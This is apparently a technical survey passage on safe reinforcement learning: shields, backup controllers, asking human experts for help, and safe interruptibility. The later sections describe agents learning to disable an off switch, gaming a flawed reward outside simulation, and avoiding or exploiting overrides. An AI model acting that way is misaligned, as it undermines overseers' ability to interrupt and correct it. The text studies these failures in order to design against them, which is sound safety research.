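The backup has to be safe only when it starts from a state where episodes begin. If η is zero and the estimates are exact, the agent under SAILR is at least as safe as the backup would have been on its own, but it may be no safer. For example, the delivery robot's clone has a 9.5% chance of swerving into the ditch during a run, so if a designer used it as the backup, the guarantee would allow about the same risk.

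The last term in the bound grows quickly, because small extra risks can add up over many steps. With γ at 0.99, a threshold of 0.05 adds 5 to the bound, so the theorem gives no guarantee, since a probability can never exceed 1. For the term to add no more than one percentage point of risk, σ and η together would have to be at most 0.0001.

SAILR is meant to leave the agent safe after training, when the backup is gone. During training, each intervention ends the episode for the learner and brings a penalty, so the learner has a reason to avoid interventions. With a penalty of 1, the bound for the finished agent has one more term, ε, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible return in this modified task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with γ at 0.99 a return can be as high as 100. An agent within 1% of that maximum may have an ε of 1, and then the bound again guarantees nothing.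 The loss in return is at most 200 times the (discounted) probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, plus ε. If that probability is 1%, the first term is 2, out of a possible return of 100.

The backup may also use actions the agent doesn't have, such as an external kill switch. The theory must then also assume that, wherever the switch would activate, the agent had an action of its own that would have prevented the activation.

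Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated tasks. In the first, run with 10 random seeds, a point-shaped robot is rewarded for circling fast at a radius of 5 but has to stay within 2.5 of the centre line, so the best-rewarded path is forbidden. The backup brakes until the robot stops. In the second, run with 8 seeds, the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, has to keep one part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1. They compared SAILR with standard methods that treat safety as a constraint on average cost. On the point robot, SAILR did better than these methods on return, safety after training and violations during training. On the half-cheetah, it had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training, and its final performance was comparable to one of the standard methods.

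The thresholds in these experiments were 0 or 0.08 for the point robot and 0.2 for the half-cheetah's planning backup. The theorem gives no useful bound at 0.08 or 0.2, so the good results at those values are evidence from simulation and don't follow from the proof.

On the half-cheetah, a simple rule that looked only one step ahead prevented every violation during training, but the agent was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the rule sometimes left the agent with no permitted action. On the point robot, they also tried a model with half the robot's true mass. This halved the predicted stopping distance, so the model overestimated how long the robot could safely wait before braking. When only entering the forbidden area counted as risk, violations accumulated and learning became unstable. Counting closeness to the area as risk led to far fewer violations.

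### Shields that learn the dynamics

A shield is a monitor that replaces unsafe actions during reinforcement learning. Older shields usually needed a model of how the world responds to each action. Recent work tries to learn that model, so the shield can be wrong at the start.

The earlier of the two papers by Goodall and Belardinelli describes a shield that is given a backup controller and an invariant set, and learns the rest using Gaussian processes. It predicts a range of outcomes for each step, and lets the agent act only if the whole range stays safe and ends in the invariant set. The permitted risks add up, so allowing a 0.0001 chance of a violation at each of 1,000 steps guarantees safety with 90% probability. The shielded agents committed some violations early in training, before the predictions became accurate, but none by the end in any of ten simulated tasks. The shield could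 reduce reward. In a task of moving a cart while balancing a pole, the shielded agent earned 30.7, compared with 152 for a method that was safe 98% of the time.

The shield kept a simulated one-legged hopping robot perfectly safe by intervening at every step, so the agent never controlled the robot. The robot still collected the full reward for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends critically on a good backup controller and a large enough invariant set. Reports should therefore always give the share of steps on which the fallback acted alongside any safety score.

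RECREG learns the backup policy alongside the agent. It divides the total permitted risk among the steps, and the backup takes over when an action would exceed that step's share. If the dynamics are known, the safety guarantee holds from the first step of training. In four small simulated tasks, RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield, an existing shield given the same information. It met the required safety level in three tasks and fell short in the fourth by less than the margin of error, at 95.1% against a target of 96%.

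When the dynamics are unknown, the guarantee requires many visits to every combination of state and action. For a task with 100 states and four actions, a ten-step look-ahead and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about a billion visits to each combination, leaving out an unspecified constant. This is a worst-case figure, and the experiments needed far fewer. But some of the combinations are dangerous, and a shield is supposed to prevent visits to those.

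*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this by keeping a set of possible dynamics and requiring safety under the worst of them. The agent's return improves as samples accumulate and the set shrinks. Demonstrations could supply the first samples safely, though the paper does not test this. They would cover only what the demonstrators did, so they would provide little evidence about swerving right, and the shield would probably keep blocking it.

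## Handing control to a human

A shield that has no evidence about an action can only block it. A person may know whether the action is safe and what to do instead, so a handover can get a robot out of situations that no default action or backup policy covers. But a handover takes the person's time, people make mistakes, and sometimes nobody is available. An agent that triggers its own handovers has to weigh these drawbacks against the risk of carrying on alone.

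### When asking is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that the agent succeeds alone, and h the probability that the human expert succeeds in the same situation. Success is worth G, failure costs L, and asking costs c. The agent should act alone if

pG − (1 − p)L > hG − (1 − h)L − c

which simplifies to

p > h − c / (G + L)

Suppose the agent gains 1 if it succeeds, loses 20 if it fails, and takes a penalty of 0.1 for asking the expert. If the expert never fails, the agent needs to be about 99.5% sure before it acts alone, because the penalty for asking lowers the threshold by only about 0.5 percentage points. If the expert fails 5% of the time, with the same loss, about 94.5% is enough.

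In the second case, though, acting alone at 94.5% confidence and asking the expert both have an expected value of −0.15. If parking has an expected value of zero, the delivery robot should park instead. Acting alone is better than parking only if the agent is more than 95.2% confident, and asking is better only if the expert succeeds more than 95.7% of the time. A rule that compares only the agent with the human leaves out the option to park.

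The probabilities are also hard to estimate. When a clone assigns probability 0.998 to going straight, it is predicting what its demonstrators would do, not its own chance of success, and it may assign just as high a probability on snow. The expert's chance of success has to be estimated for the situations the agent hands over, which are likely to be harder than average. A person who is right 99% of the time overall may do much worse on them.

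The rule covers a single decision and leaves out what the agent learns from the answer. If one answer settles ten similar situations, the penalty for asking is only 0.01 per situation. This favours asking early and raises the question of whether an agent can learn enough from the answers that it no longer needs to ask.

### Learning where the traps are

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies environments with traps, states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can get. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 each time it is pressed and the other ends all reward permanently. If the agent has no way to know in advance which is which, no algorithm can do well in both possible environments. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent starts afresh after each episode.

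Kosoy instead lets the agent delegate an action to an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a long-term optimal action with at least some small probability. The agent also needs a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and one of them has to be true. It then works like this:

1. At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and plans the best policy for it.
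2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on the list. If all of them give the advisor some chance of taking that action in that state, the agent takes it.
3. If any of them rules the action out, the agent delegates and watches what the advisor does.
4. It updates the probabilities and drops hypotheses that have become too unlikely.

The agent treats the advisor's behaviour as evidence of safety, because an action the advisor sometimes takes can't be a trap. It delegates when its hypotheses disagree about the advisor, so the advisor's choice tends to count against some of them. Like the pessimistic imitator, the agent needs agreement among its remaining hypotheses, but it also uses rewards and can do better than its advisor. An advisor who makes the best choice one time in twenty is good enough, as long as the other nineteen choices are safe.

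Regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. If H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), Kosoy's bound on total regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). Over a horizon 10,000 times longer, the agent would delegate about ten times as many times in total, and its average regret per step would be a tenth as large.

The regret bound contains the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so with 100 hypotheses it is uninformative until the horizon exceeds 10¹² steps, even if every other factor is set to 1. The advisor must also meet a strict condition. A driver who swerves into the ditch once in a thousand steps violates it, and the agent could then treat the swerve as safe.

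### Why some agents have to keep asking

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use the finite list of hypotheses. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a human expert, called a mentor. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it on every step. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only what the expert would do. Its regret is the expert's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

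Their first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which an agent asks the expert for help tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the expert would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and payoffs that change as fast as the proof permits, a wrong action removes at most 0.005% of the chance of survival. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it gets no answer in at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe through all million steps is then about 1 in 77,000.

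The proof uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but slower than the number of steps. If there were too few sections, the agent could ask once in each. If there were as many sections as steps, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would have a fair chance of surviving even if it were always wrong.

### When the questions can stop

The positive result adds two main conditions. The expert's policy has to come from a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. (In technical terms, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that aren't too concentrated.) And advice must carry over between similar situations. If x and x′ are two inputs, using the expert's action for x′ in situation x may lower the payoff by at most

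L · ‖x − x′‖

where L is now a fixed constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs.

The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm and updates it with the expert's answers to occasional random questions. It also asks whenever the expert has never chosen its proposed action for a nearby input. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one, because any mistaken action was right for a nearby input. As the planned run gets longer, the agent uses a stricter distance threshold, and both the total harm from mistakes and the share of steps on which it asks tend to zero.

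The follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives settings that show how the risk adds up. Suppose a single number describes each situation and the run lasts 10⁸ steps. With constants set to 1 and logarithms left out, the agent asks about a million random questions, makes about 100 mistakes, and loses at most 0.0001 on each. The total added risk is about 1%, and the agent asks on about 1% of steps. If ten numbers describe each situation, both figures rise to about 43%. Halving them would require a run about four million times longer.

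The 2025 paper also extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an environment with irreversible changes and no resets. The extension works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so the guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that meets the similarity condition, including functions that measure how far the agent strays from the states the expert would have reached. An agent that rarely strays and mostly acts as the expert would can't earn much less than the expert. Plaut and colleagues prove that over T steps the agent earns less than the expert by at most T + 1 times the catastrophe bound, so a bound of 0.01 limits the average loss to about 1% of the maximum reward per step.

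However, this agent doesn't use rewards to choose its actions. It is closer to DAgger with a good trigger for handing over control than to reinforcement learning, and the theorem guarantees only that it will do nearly as well as the expert. Kosoy's agent can improve on its advisor, but only with finite lists of states and hypotheses.

The similarity condition can also fail near a sharp boundary. The delivery robot moves 0.2 m between decisions and needs 0.5 m to stop. At 0.70 m from the ditch, the expert can safely drive on for one more step. At 0.69 m, the same choice puts the robot 1 cm over the edge. Since the payoff falls from 1 to 0 within a centimetre, L has to be at least 100 per metre, and the risk bound is proportional to L. A better description of the state would put these two positions far apart. Plaut and colleagues suggest the same for medical scans on which a tiny difference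 in the size of a spot changes the risk. The agent needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar each situation is, though not the description itself, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has such a measure.

They suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent wouldn't have to ask about every kind of situation. Demonstrations collected for behaviour cloning would be an obvious source of this data, although the theorem doesn't yet include them.

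### Do agents ask at the right moment?

In practice, an agent's tools for detecting unfamiliar situations are imperfect. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several such tools in CoinRun, a video game where the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the expert.

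Asking for help improved results whichever trigger was used. But triggers based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action mostly fired at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Its uncertainty was low when it made the mistake and rose only when the expected reward failed to arrive.

Asking the expert for help at random, with a fixed probability, clearly beat the triggers based on action uncertainty. Triggers that detected unusual observations also beat them, but did no better than random asking. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking helped because it brought in the expert early in the level.

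To see how much better a trigger could be, the researchers trained two on the test levels themselves, which a real designer couldn't do. One took the game's images as input, and requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other used only the agent's internal representation, and requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without. It had learned to request help near ledges, where an expert's jump often led to the coin. Both did far better than the practical triggers, but the second one's behaviour suggests that the agent's network had never learned to represent the coin, and a trigger can't respond to information missing from its input.

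This agent learned only by reinforcement learning. Cloning might have the same effect if a feature made no difference to the demonstrators' actions, since the clone could imitate them without representing it. The study didn't test this.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, covers 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent trains without the expert, then faces changed tasks in which it can hand over control and take it back. They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 trained policies, scoring each one over a range of penalties for using the expert's time.

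No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random was among the strongest methods. Simple measures of the agent's confidence beat a more complex detector of unusual inputs in 10 environments. A trigger trained on the test tasks with the real expert did substantially better than the practical methods in 10 environments, so the practical methods could be improved. Danesh and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the narrow range of rules available to these methods, such as a single threshold on confidence.

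The designer also has to choose that threshold before the agent has encountered the new tasks or the expert. Danesh and colleagues choose it using a rehearsal, in which the trained agent stands in for the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy stands in for the agent. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. That figure somewhat overstates how well the tuning works, because the benchmark leaves out environments where they couldn't build a realistic rehearsal.

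I wouldn't recommend random asking for dangerous tasks on the strength of its success elsewhere. Random asking works when help at almost any time improves the outcome. If the delivery robot asks on a random 10% of steps, it still makes 90% of the swerves into the ditch that it would otherwise have made. Random asking is more useful as a baseline, because if a trigger can't beat it, there is no evidence that the trigger detects anything useful.

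### Adjusting the trigger as answers arrive

A fixed threshold also goes out of date if the expert starts doing the task differently. Clones trained on the same old demonstrations may all agree on the old way, so measuring their disagreement won't reveal the change. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) uses the expert's answers to recalibrate the trigger while the robot works.

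The robot predicts an action and puts an interval around it, which should contain the expert's action 90% of the time. After each answer, it changes the width q:

q_new = q + (γ / p) · (miss − 0.1)

Here miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of getting an answer at that step. If γ/p is 0.05, a miss widens the interval by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Dividing by p gives rare answers more weight. When the interval becomes too wide, the robot asks for help.

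In a simulated task of moving a cup, the expert changed the goal partway through the experiment. Expert interventions rose from about 20% of steps to about 60% with this method, but to only about 30% with EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method that relies partly on disagreement among clones. This method also adapted to the new goal faster. When the expert's goal stayed the same, the two methods performed about equally well. On a real robot that wiped a whiteboard, the method triggered more requests for help after the expert switched from straight strokes to zigzags, and the retrained robot produced clearer zigzags.

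The guarantee covers only the long-run share of misses, so an interval that is right on 90% of steps could still be wrong every time the robot comes near the ditch. The guarantee also depends only on the distance between the robot's action and the expert's, so a harmless difference counts as much as a dangerous one of the same size. Zhao and colleagues assume that the expert answers every request.

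### Counting the person's time

*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) combines demonstrations and reinforcement learning with a penalty for human help. Before each episode, the system chooses between a human operator and a learning controller. Some tests add a fixed controller as a third option. A demonstration carries a penalty of 1, and a failure carries a penalty of 5 to account for the time it takes to rescue the robot. The learner trains on its own experience and on the demonstrations, using a cloning loss and a Q-filter.

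The system predicts each controller's success from the starting state. If p̂ is the estimated probability of success and σ̂ its uncertainty, the predicted cost of letting the learner try is

5 · (1 − p̂ − α · σ̂)

If this is below 1, the learner controls the episode. With α = 0, that happens when p̂ exceeds 80%, which is the asking rule with different penalties. A positive α gives an uncertain controller more chances, and the system learns from the results. At the start, p̂ is 0.8 and σ̂ is 0.35, so with α = 1 the system lets the learner try straight away. That is reasonable when a failure takes up five units of someone's time. Beside a ditch, uncertainty should count against the agent, which means reversing the sign of α.

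The table gives average total costs over 15 runs. The last row is calculated from the experiments' assumption that the human always succeeds.

| Method | Pushing a block, 1,200 episodes | Simulated navigation, 400 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by predicted cost (α = 1) | 820 | 366 |
| Fixed number of demonstrations first, best result | 934 | 349 |
| Fixed controller alone | 1,613 | 443 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4,947 | 1,811 |
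| Human every time | 1,200 | 400 |

Choosing by predicted cost was clearly best for pushing the block. In the navigation task, which the robot could learn from demonstrations alone, giving 130 demonstrations at the start had a slightly lower cost. In another test, limited to 120 demonstrations, the selective system reached a high success rate sooner than one that used them all at the beginning. It asked for help at starting points where the learner was still weak, so the learner gained more from the demonstrations.

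On a real robot driving through a partly closed door, both methods used 142 demonstrations over 400 episodes. Counting each demonstration as 1 and each failure as 5, the total cost was 442 when choosing by predicted cost (60 failures) and 517 when giving the demonstrations first (75 failures). Each method was run only once. The total would have been 400 if a person had driven every time, which is lower than with either method. Training the robot would reduce the total cost only if the robot kept working long enough after it had learned.

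*Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) lets control switch between the machine and the human at every step. A triage policy compares the total penalty expected if the machine chooses the next action with the total expected if the human does. Both totals include penalties from later steps, which the one-step asking rule leaves out. The machine's policy and the triage policy train together, so the machine can specialise in the situations it will handle.

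The first of two training stages uses records of the human working alone. The second runs human and machine together, because switching between them adds mental effort and may worsen the human's decisions in ways the records can't show. In simulated driving, the combination did better than several competing methods. The human was also simulated, so this result doesn't measure how much switching harms real drivers' decisions.

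Specialisation may make a machine a poor substitute when the human is unavailable. The training formula of Straitouri and colleagues gives no weight to states in which the machine never acts, so a machine trained to complement a person may be least competent in the states where it relies on that person. This follows from the formula, but they did not test it.

### Can the person take over?

Most of this work assumes that the expert is always present and answers at once. Automated driving offers the clearest evidence against that assumption. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked each of 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, both after only watching the system and after reading. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were generally slower after reading.

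A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 57 metres in the shortest of these times and 771 metres in the longest. Drivers may respond faster in an emergency, so the longest time doesn't predict how long they would take when a crash is imminent. But a designer who plans for the average driver leaves the slower ones without enough time. Drivers can also take the wheel before they understand the traffic, so a quick takeover may still be a bad one.

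It is hard to keep watching for a rare event. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens. She also points out that people lose skills they no longer use, yet automation leaves them the most difficult cases. In simulated cockpit experiments, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, found that people who also had other tasks to do missed more automation failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied.

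The theory doesn't account for this, because it treats the expert's policy as fixed while the agent asks less and less. If rare requests make the expert worse, the asking rule can add to the decline. With the values used earlier, a drop in the expert's reliability from 99.9% to 95% lowers the agent's threshold for acting alone from about 99.4% to 94.5%. The agent then asks even less, and the expert gets less practice. I inferred this feedback loop, and none of the studies above measured it. Designers could interrupt it by giving the operator regular practice, checking that the operator is alert, or keeping some requests that the agent doesn't strictly need.

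SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, distinguishes two kinds of fallback. A level 3 system may rely on a fallback-ready user, who doesn't have to watch the road but must be able to respond when the system issues a request. A level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without relying on anyone to respond. An agent whose only fallback is to request human help is like a level 3 system, so its safety is limited by how ready the person is to respond.

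### When nobody answers

The asking rule needs one more probability to cover silence. If the expert answers in time with probability q, and the fallback used otherwise is worth D, asking is worth

q · [hG − (1 − h)L] + (1 − q) · D − c

Suppose the expert succeeds 99% of the time and answers in time in 90% of cases. If the robot can park without penalty when no answer comes in time, D is 0, and the robot should act alone only when it is at least 98.1% sure. If it is certain to crash without an answer, D is −20, and the threshold falls to 88.6% because asking is dangerous too.

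The agent therefore has to ask for help while a safe fallback is still available. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1 metre per second when it sees a snowdrift 8 metres ahead. Allowing for one more decision step and the braking distance, it can wait about 7.3 seconds for an answer before it has to brake. If it slows to a quarter of that speed as soon as it asks, it can wait about 30 seconds. Slowing down gives a slow expert time to respond, has little downside, and does not commit the robot to any course of action.

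If the human hasn't responded by the deadline, a monitor outside the agent should start the fallback automatically. Under UN Regulation No. 157, for example, a car with automated lane keeping begins a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. It normally does so no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Silence should never count as permission, whether it follows a takeover request in a car, an alarm to a grid operator or an approval request from a language-model agent.

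The situation may also change before the expert's answer arrives. "Drive on" may be good advice when the robot is 8 metres from the snowdrift but bad advice once it has stopped with its wheels in the snow. If the situation has changed, the system should discard the answer, show the expert the current situation, and hand over control only after the expert has confirmed it.

If no automatic fallback is safe for long, as with the infusion pump, the agent must run only while someone is on duty and able to respond. Plaut and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the theory. They think high-stakes applications should have an expert who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use the agent without one.

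## What an agent learns when its action is replaced

When a person takes over from the delivery robot, or a monitor makes it brake, the agent receives a reward and a next state that result from an action it didn't choose. What the agent learns from them depends on which quantity its algorithm estimates and on whether it records the proposed action or the executed one.

### Interruptions that become part of the task

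Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Work outside therefore averages 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The designer considered the outside work more important, but the interruptions have changed the task.

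An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, not as an event in the world. If the agent's policy is π and the interruption follows the policy π_int, the system executes action a with probability

θ · I(s) · π_int(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

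I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. During learning, θ has to stay below 1 and approach it only gradually, because if an interruption always takes effect in some state, the agent may never find out what its own actions do there.

In one schedule that satisfies the proof's conditions, the probability of exploring at random and the probability that an interruption fails both fall as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state. After 10,000 visits, each is 1%. If a state always calls for an interruption and the agent has four actions, any given action that neither the agent nor the interruption selects by preference would happen about 3.6 times in the first million visits. The proof only requires that this count keep growing, but the growth is very slow, and even those few tries may be too many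 beside a real ditch.

### Four ways to learn from modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this idea. An ordinary decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. Their modified-action decision process adds one more function:

P_A(a | π, s)

The function gives the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without an override, it equals π(a | s). With an action mask, it equals the action's probability under the masked and rescaled policy. The function depends on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act. It can also describe a worn motor that doesn't carry out its commands.

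In an ordinary decision process, the usual learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. With overrides, they can lead to different ones. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, looks for values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

where a is the executed action and γ is the discount factor. P_A doesn't appear in this equation. Overrides affect which experiences the learner collects, but not the values it eventually reaches, as long as every action keeps happening in every state. The agent therefore learns the best policy for a world without overrides.

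Sarsa, another standard algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the next action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

When actions can be overridden, versions of Sarsa differ in which next action, a′, they use in the update. Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from the agent's own policy and ends up with the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the system executed, so its values reflect future overrides but not an override on the current action. Orseau and Armstrong had already proved that ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible, and that drawing a′ from the agent's own policy makes it safely interruptible.

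The last objective is to maximise total reward directly. Evolution strategies, for example, test variations of a whole policy and move towards those that get more reward. They don't rely on any assumption about how actions lead to rewards, so they account for every override, including one on the current action.

An invented example shows how the four differ. The delivery robot can take a detour worth 6 or a narrow stretch beside the ditch. Driving the stretch fast is worth 10, driving it slowly 8, and being stopped there 0. A supervisor stops the robot nine times out of ten when it proposes to drive fast, but lets it through often enough for the learner to find out what driving fast is worth.

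| Learner | Route | Proposal on the narrow stretch | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Narrow stretch | Fast | 1 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Narrow stretch | Fast | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Detour | Fast, if it were there | 6 |
| Direct reward maximisation | Narrow stretch | Slow | 8 |

Empirical Sarsa learns that the stretch goes badly, but not that its own proposed action is the reason. Direct maximisation can do what the supervisor wanted, but it doesn't always. When Langlois and Everitt had a supervisor approve agents based on a simulation, evolution strategies, a form of direct maximisation, learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit a flawed reward in reality.

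### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also used slightly modified versions of two tests from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In Off-Switch, an agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 50 and loses 1 per step. On the way it passes a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends at step 100. It can take a longer path over a button that disables the interruption. If, for illustration, the direct path takes 10 steps and the path over the button takes 16, the agent averages −30 on the direct path and earns 34 on the other. The designer still wants the agent to avoid the button.

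In Whisky-Gold, the agent can get a small reward by drinking whisky on the way to the goal. After it drinks, a random action replaces the one it chose 90% of the time. In the version Langlois and Everitt used, the random actions mostly lead away from the goal. The designer wants the agent not to drink.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
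| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Each algorithm passes one test and fails the other, because something replaces the agent's action in both tests and an algorithm takes account of replaced actions either in both or in neither. Only the designer knows that the agent should ignore the supervisor's interruptions but avoid the effects of the whisky. The final policies agreed across all runs of each algorithm, although individual virtual Sarsa runs switched between strategies during Off-Switch training.

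Leike and colleagues had suggested that the difference depended on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or a different one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

The designer can get both tests right by choosing which action Q-learning records in each. If it records the proposed action after the agent has drunk the whisky, the agent treats the random replacement as part of the environment and learns to avoid the bottle. For the off switch, Q-learning should keep recording the executed action. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the replacement depends on what the policy does in the current state, not on the rest of the policy.

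The same choice of which action to record arises when the delivery robot proposes swerving right and a limit makes it go straight instead. Recording the reward under "right" misleads the learner about the ditch only if someone later removes the limit. It is therefore better to record the proposed action if the override is permanent, and the executed action if the override exists only during training. Logging both actions lets the designer decide later.

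But recording the executed action doesn't show the learner what a blocked action would have done. If a monitor blocks every right swerve near the ditch, the learner never updates its value for swerving right there. The best possible return in the lane task is 0, so if all values start at 0, swerving right keeps the same value as driving perfectly. Q-learning's convergence guarantee doesn't apply, because one of the actions never happens.

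### Policy gradients starting from a clone

It is less clear how policy-gradient methods respond to overrides. Leike and colleagues say these methods are not safely interruptible but can sometimes be made so with a simple change. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy are easy to make safely interruptible.

Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a one-step choice among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The system was designed to favour actions the policy rated low. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to propose mostly the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals about evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, the lowest score. They left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to later work.

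The standard update suggests part of the answer. For a return G and a baseline b (the usual return from that state), each recorded action a changes the weights by

η · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where η is the step size and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes a more probable. G includes whatever later overrides did to the return, so earlier actions that led to costly overrides become less likely. If the learner records the proposed action, and the override depends only on the state and that proposal, the average update points towards higher actual return. The agent then takes account of overrides, as in direct maximisation.

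If the learner records the executed action instead, it treats the fallback's choice as the agent's own. The usual correction multiplies the update by the action's probability under the agent's policy, divided by its probability of being executed. If a clone parks once in 10,000 times and the fallback always parks in the same state, this factor is 0.0001. The agent then learns almost nothing from the fallback's action, but without the correction it may simply copy the fallback. Both consequences follow from the formula, and none of the experiments above tested them.

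A clone starts with no learned reason to avoid overrides, because cloning uses no reward and the demonstrators had no supervisor to evade. Reinforcement learning can supply a reason later, though the change takes longer if the clone rarely avoids overrides at first. Suppose a clone in Off-Switch takes the path over the button in one run out of 1,000 and the direct path in the rest. The button path returns 34 on average, and the direct path returns −30. With a step size of 0.01, and average updates instead of random samples, the clone takes the button path more than half the time after about 800 updates. If it had started at 10%, it would have needed only about 10 updates.

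A KL budget of 10 nats wouldn't prevent it either, since raising an action's probability from one in 1,000 to certainty uses only 6.9 nats. An authority limit that keeps the off switch out of the agent's reach is a more dependable safeguard.

### Who gets credit for the fallback's reward

Even an agent that can't disable its fallback may come to depend on it. Suppose the fallback earns 0.8 per step, the agent's early attempts earn 0.5, and with enough practice the agent could earn 0.95. If the learner credits the agent with the fallback's reward, deferring appears to earn 0.3 more per step than acting. The agent then defers more, practises less, and may never reach 0.95.

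Suppose the agent needs 1,000 steps of practice and earns 0.5 on each, for a total of 300 less than the fallback would have earned. After that, it earns 0.15 more per step than the fallback and makes up the loss in another 2,000 steps. For a robot that will work for years, practising is clearly worthwhile. But an ordinary learner compares deferring with acting at its current skill and doesn't count future improvement. Even an agent that could foresee its improvement would need a discount factor above about 0.9996 to choose 1,000 steps of practice. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would accept at most 40 steps.

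The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty c whenever the fallback acts, which makes deferring worth 0.8 − c. Suppose also that in snow even the trained agent would earn only 0.2, while the fallback still earns 0.8.

| Situation | Agent | Fallback | Desired choice | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lane, early in training | 0.5 | 0.8 | Act, for practice | Above 0.3 |
| Clear lane, after training | 0.95 | 0.8 | Act | Any, or none |
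| Snow, after training | 0.2 | 0.8 | Defer | Below 0.6 |

A penalty between 0.3 and 0.6 works in all three situations. A penalty of 5 would make the agent act alone in the snow and in almost every other situation. If the agent's first attempts earned only 0.1, the penalty would have to be above 0.7 to make the agent practise and below 0.6 to keep it from acting alone in the snow, so no fixed penalty would work.

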